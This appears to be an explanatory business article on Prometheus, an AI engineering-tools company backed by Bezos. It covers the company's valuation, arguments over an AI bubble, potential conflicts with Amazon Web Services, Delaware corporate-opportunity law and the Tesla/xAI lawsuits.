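| Company | What it is developing | Valuation | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | Engineering tools | $41 billion | June 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Advanced AI | $32 billion | April 2025 |
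| Thinking Machines | General AI models | $12 billion | July 2025 |
| Physical Intelligence | AI for robots | $5.6 billion | November 2025 |

The other companies' valuations are from 2025, and AI startup valuations have changed a lot since then, so the table is a rough comparison. These companies mostly compete with Prometheus for researchers, chips and investors rather than customers. When Prometheus's existence became public, Fortune (2025) compared its funding with the $3 billion raised by Safe Superintelligence and the $2 billion raised by Thinking Machines. Both had well-known founders from OpenAI, and Prometheus had already raised more than the two combined.

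The Daily Upside noted that Bezos has invested in Physical Intelligence too. He also invested in Periodic Labs, which started with a $300 million seed round, one-fortieth the size of Prometheus's Series B.

A better comparison for Prometheus is Ansys, a major maker of conventional simulation software. Synopsys, which sells chip design software, completed its purchase of Ansys in July 2025 for about $35 billion. Investors valued Prometheus at more than that, though it had no product on sale. Ansys had revenue of about $2.5 billion in 2024 and customers in most of the industries Bezos talks about.

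Investors must therefore expect Prometheus to grow far larger than a simulation company. Suppose they want to triple their money in ten years, a return of 11.6 percent a year, and later funding rounds reduce their share by a fifth. Prometheus would then have to be worth about $154 billion. At a valuation of 25 times annual profit, it would need to earn $6.2 billion a year. With a 30 percent profit margin, that would require about $20.5 billion in annual revenue, eight times what Ansys had.

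That is a lot of engineering software, but Bezos describes manufacturing as a market worth tens of trillions of dollars, and $20.5 billion is only about 0.1 percent of $20 trillion. The $41 billion price is very high if the tools only make simulations faster, because manufacturers will probably pay for them out of their software budgets. Manufacturers could pay much more if the tools bring products to market years earlier.

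Prometheus is small beside the largest technology companies. Amazon's capital spending for 2026 is roughly $220 billion, according to Tiarsmith, which is equivalent to Prometheus's Series B every 20 days. Prometheus will therefore find it hard to win by buying the most compute. It has to get more from its specialized data and models than a much richer company could get from a general model.

### Bezos on bubbles

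In a bubble, investors pay high prices mainly because they expect others to pay even more, and they lose heavily when that stops. Prometheus is easy to criticize as part of a bubble because it has a famous founder, a huge valuation and no disclosed revenue. Other AI companies also have high valuations. The research firm CB Insights, cited by The Daily Upside, counted 498 private AI companies worth at least $1 billion each in August 2025. Together they were worth $2.7 trillion, an average of $5.4 billion.

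At Italian Tech Week in Turin in October 2025, Bezos called the AI boom an "industrial bubble" and said that these are much less harmful than financial bubbles, such as a banking crisis. He argued that excited investors fund both good and bad ideas, and that many lose their money but society keeps the inventions. His example was biotechnology in the 1990s, when many companies failed but some developed drugs that saved lives.

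Bezos also cited, as a sign of the excitement, that investors were giving a couple of billion dollars to a team of six people with no product. Six weeks later, the public learned that Prometheus, which also had no product, had $6.2 billion and nearly 100 employees.

Overinvestment can leave useful infrastructure behind. Telephone companies laid too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s, and several went bankrupt, but the cable later carried cheap internet traffic. A failed AI company might leave something equally useful, depending on what it bought. Graphics chips become outdated in a few years, and a company that rented them would leave none behind.

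If Prometheus failed, its most valuable assets would be its data and trained models, which a creditor or competitor might buy and keep private. Failed biotechnology companies often leave published trials and patents that others can learn from, but Prometheus has not published a paper. Its employees would take their experience elsewhere, which is probably the surest benefit. Bezos's reply would be stronger if the company published some of its methods or gave researchers access to its simulations.

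The reply also addresses society's gains but not the investors' losses. BlackRock mostly manages other people's money, including pensions. However, Prometheus sold shares in its funding rounds rather than borrowing, so a collapse would mainly hurt its shareholders and suppliers and would be less likely to bring down a bank.

Some critics worry about circular investment, in which a supplier invests in its own customer and gets some of that money back as sales. In April 2026, for example, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, which committed to spending $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, 宇航猿 reports. The criticism applies less to Prometheus, because Bezos invested in it personally and Amazon has no announced stake, although Prometheus does buy from Amazon.

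### Buying from Amazon

Faber asked about the relationship with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Bezos first answered hypothetically, saying it was "easy to imagine" Prometheus as an AWS customer and that any dealings "would be arm's length", meaning each side would bargain as it would with a stranger. He then said that Prometheus had compute from many sources because it was so scarce that "you get it where you can". Bajaj added that these sources included AWS.

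So Prometheus was already a customer in June. CNBC's transcript gives no amount, and the founders named no other supplier.

Amazon is a public company and Bezos is its executive chairman, but he owns less than a tenth of it. If he owns a larger share of Prometheus, he gains whenever value moves from Amazon to Prometheus. Let $a$ be his share of Amazon, $p$ his share of Prometheus and $D$ a discount from one to the other. Ignoring taxes, his personal gain is

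$$(p-a)\,D$$

If Bezos owns 9 percent of Amazon and 40 percent of Prometheus, which is only a guess, a $100 million discount from AWS would cost him $9 million as an Amazon shareholder and bring him $40 million as a Prometheus shareholder, a net gain of $31 million. Because he could gain from a discount, shareholders would want someone else to approve the contract. There is no sign that AWS has given Prometheus a discount.

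Early access to chips may be a more valuable favor than a low price. When chips are scarce, a company could pay the normal rate but get them six months before everyone else, and comparing its bill with other customers' bills would not reveal the favor. Amazon's directors could check for this by asking who else was waiting for the same machines.

US securities rules require public companies to disclose deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director has a material interest. They normally do so in the proxy statement they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. Bezos runs Prometheus and owns part of it, so a large AWS contract would probably qualify. Amazon's next proxy statement, due in spring 2027, will cover all of 2026 and should give outsiders a better idea of how much business the companies do together.

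In 2023 the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund, an Amazon shareholder, sued the company's directors over satellite launch contracts, including some awarded to Bezos's company Blue Origin. The fund alleged that the directors had approved the contracts without properly considering SpaceX, a rival of Blue Origin. Amazon rejected the claims. Records of competing offers and of who made the decision would be just as important if anyone questioned an AWS contract with Prometheus.

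Amazon could also become a Prometheus customer. Bezos told Faber that setting up data centers is a kind of manufacturing, and that Amazon or any other large cloud company could use Prometheus's tools to improve them. Saving 1 percent of Amazon's $220 billion would amount to $2.2 billion in a year. Amazon would be an excellent first customer, but a sale to it would be weaker evidence of demand than a sale to Microsoft, which has no reason to please Bezos.

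The same is true of Blue Origin, which he called a "case study for a customer" and which has privately tested Prometheus's tools. When Bezos was Blue Origin's only source of capital, the financial interest on its side of any deal was mostly his own. The company has since raised over $10 billion at a valuation of $140 billion, according to SatNews' *Blue Origin Raises Over $10 Billion at $140 Billion Valuation* (2026). If outside investors supplied that money, they will want Blue Origin to pay as little as possible for the tools, while JPMorgan and the other investors in Prometheus will want it to pay full price.

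### Could Amazon have claimed the idea?

Axios reported that Prometheus has no corporate ties to Amazon or Blue Origin. Bezos's wish for a separate, focused company is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether Amazon should have had the chance to pursue the idea first.

Amazon is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law forbids directors and officers to take a business opportunity that belongs to their company. The leading case is *Guth v. Loft*, from 1939. Charles Guth was president of Loft, a company that sold candy and ran soda fountains. He gained control of Pepsi-Cola, then a bankrupt brand, and built it up using Loft's money, employees and premises. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the opportunity had belonged to Loft and awarded Loft his Pepsi shares.

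In *Broz v. Cellular Information Systems* (1996), the court ruled for Robert Broz, who owned a mobile phone company and was an outside director of another, Cellular Information Systems (CIS). A broker had offered Broz a license to provide phone service in part of rural Michigan. The broker had not offered it to CIS, which had recently come out of bankruptcy and was selling licenses. Broz asked several CIS directors informally, and they were not interested. The court said that formally presenting an opportunity to the board gives a director a kind of safe harbor but is not always required.

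Judges weigh four questions from these cases together, and no single answer decides the matter.

**Could the company afford the opportunity?** Amazon clearly could. The whole $14.5 billion equals about 24 days of its capital spending.

Prometheus may fall within Amazon's line of business, which courts read broadly to include activities that a company has the knowledge and ability to take up. Amazon sells AI services, designs its own chips, and makes robots and satellites, so it has many engineers who could use or help develop AI engineering software. But it is not known for selling such software, and a court could decide that "AI" is far too broad a description of a business, since otherwise an Amazon director could hardly invest in any AI company.

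A company's interest or expectancy in an opportunity usually means something more definite than being able to benefit from it, such as a contract, negotiations or an existing plan. Nothing public suggests that Amazon was negotiating with Bajaj or planning a similar company in late 2024. Evidence of an internal Amazon project on AI for engineering at that time would considerably strengthen the case that Amazon had such an interest.

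Bezos's role at Prometheus may conflict with his duties as a director of Amazon, where he still works on AI. He may know which chips Amazon plans to buy and which researchers it hopes to hire, and Prometheus wants both. Prometheus is also Amazon's customer and may become its supplier. Amazon can manage some of this by keeping him out of particular decisions, but he would still know what he had already learned there.

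Judges also consider how the director came across the opportunity. Bezos says he started as an investor, and if Bajaj approached him as a wealthy individual, his position resembles Broz's. If the idea came out of his work at Amazon, or if he used its employees or research, his position would be closer to Guth's. There is no public evidence that he did, and published accounts of where Prometheus's recruits came from do not mention Amazon.

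The timing complicates the analysis because buying shares in an incubator's new company is a much smaller step than running it. A board that would not have minded the investment in 2024 might have objected to Bezos taking the job in 2025. Amazon's directors could have largely removed the problem by considering the opportunity and turning it down. Delaware law also lets a company give up its claim to certain kinds of opportunity in advance. Bezos's remarks about focus explain why he preferred a separate company, but they don't show whether Amazon's board had any say.

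### The suits against Musk

The closest recent parallel is a dispute over Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023 while chief executive of Tesla. Tesla shareholders brought derivative suits alleging that he had started a competitor to Tesla's AI work and diverted employees and scarce chips to xAI. In a derivative suit, shareholders sue on behalf of their company, and any money recovered goes to the company.

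Three such suits were filed in Delaware's Court of Chancery on May 24, June 10 and June 13, 2024, according to the legal news service Mondaq. They also covered other matters, including alleged insider trading. A few hours after the last suit was filed, Tesla's shareholders voted to move the company's incorporation from Delaware to Texas, with a new bylaw that required derivative suits to be filed in Texas courts.

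On April 13, 2026, Vice Chancellor Bonnie David enforced the bylaw and dismissed all three lawsuits. She wrote that she would not "second-guess Tesla stockholders' chosen forum" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move*, 2026). She ruled on where shareholders could sue, not on whether Musk had breached his duties by founding xAI. The shareholders appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on May 13 (Price, *Tesla Shareholders Appeal Suit Dismissal Tied To Texas Move*, 2026).

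Moving to Texas lets a company restrict derivative suits, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026) explains. Texas law allows a company to require that shareholders own up to 3 percent of it before they bring such a suit. In a company worth $1 trillion, 3 percent would be $30 billion of shares, more than almost any pension fund would own.

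The case against Musk looks stronger on the facts than one against Bezos would. Musk was running Tesla day to day and had told investors to think of it as an AI company, whereas Bezos had stepped down as Amazon's chief executive more than three years before he invested in Prometheus. The Tesla shareholders also alleged that specific employees and chips had gone to xAI, and nobody has publicly made a similar allegation about Prometheus.

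Delaware has also become a harder place to bring such a suit. Shareholders usually have to show that the board could not fairly decide whether the company should sue. Bloomberg Law's *Ruling Seals Musk-Induced Corporate Power Shift* (2026) reports that a 2025 state law strengthened the presumption that directors are independent and narrowed the definition of a controlling shareholder. It also reports that the state's supreme court unanimously upheld the law in February 2026. Under that law, a shareholder without a majority generally counts as controlling only if they have at least a third of the votes and power over how the company is run. Bezos has far less than a third of Amazon, though he may have influence over its directors as its founder.

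### Merging the companies

A merger would end some of these conflicts, because Prometheus could hardly overcharge or favor a company it belonged to. At the Semafor conference in November, Bezos was asked whether he would follow Musk, who was then trying to combine his own businesses. Bezos laughed at the idea, said that he did not see it "right now", and added, "I have nothing to announce." Tiarsmith interprets "right now" as a hint that he may change his mind. But Bezos may just have been cautious, because he chairs a public company and knows that a careless remark could move its share price.

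Agreeing on a price would be the hardest part. Tesla and SpaceX ended their merger talks in December after disagreeing about valuation, SatNews reported. Both companies had sales on which to base a valuation, while Prometheus has only the price its investors paid in June. If Amazon bought Prometheus for $10 billion more than it was worth, Bezos would gain $3.1 billion under the same assumed shareholdings as before. Amazon's independent directors would need their own estimate of what the technology could do, and they would probably want to see it finish a few products first.

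Amazon could easily pay $41 billion for Prometheus, but being acquired might hurt Prometheus, which wants thousands of manufacturers as customers. Some of them sell products that compete with Amazon's. Microsoft and Google, which also build data centers and design chips, would have good reason not to send their drawings to an Amazon subsidiary.
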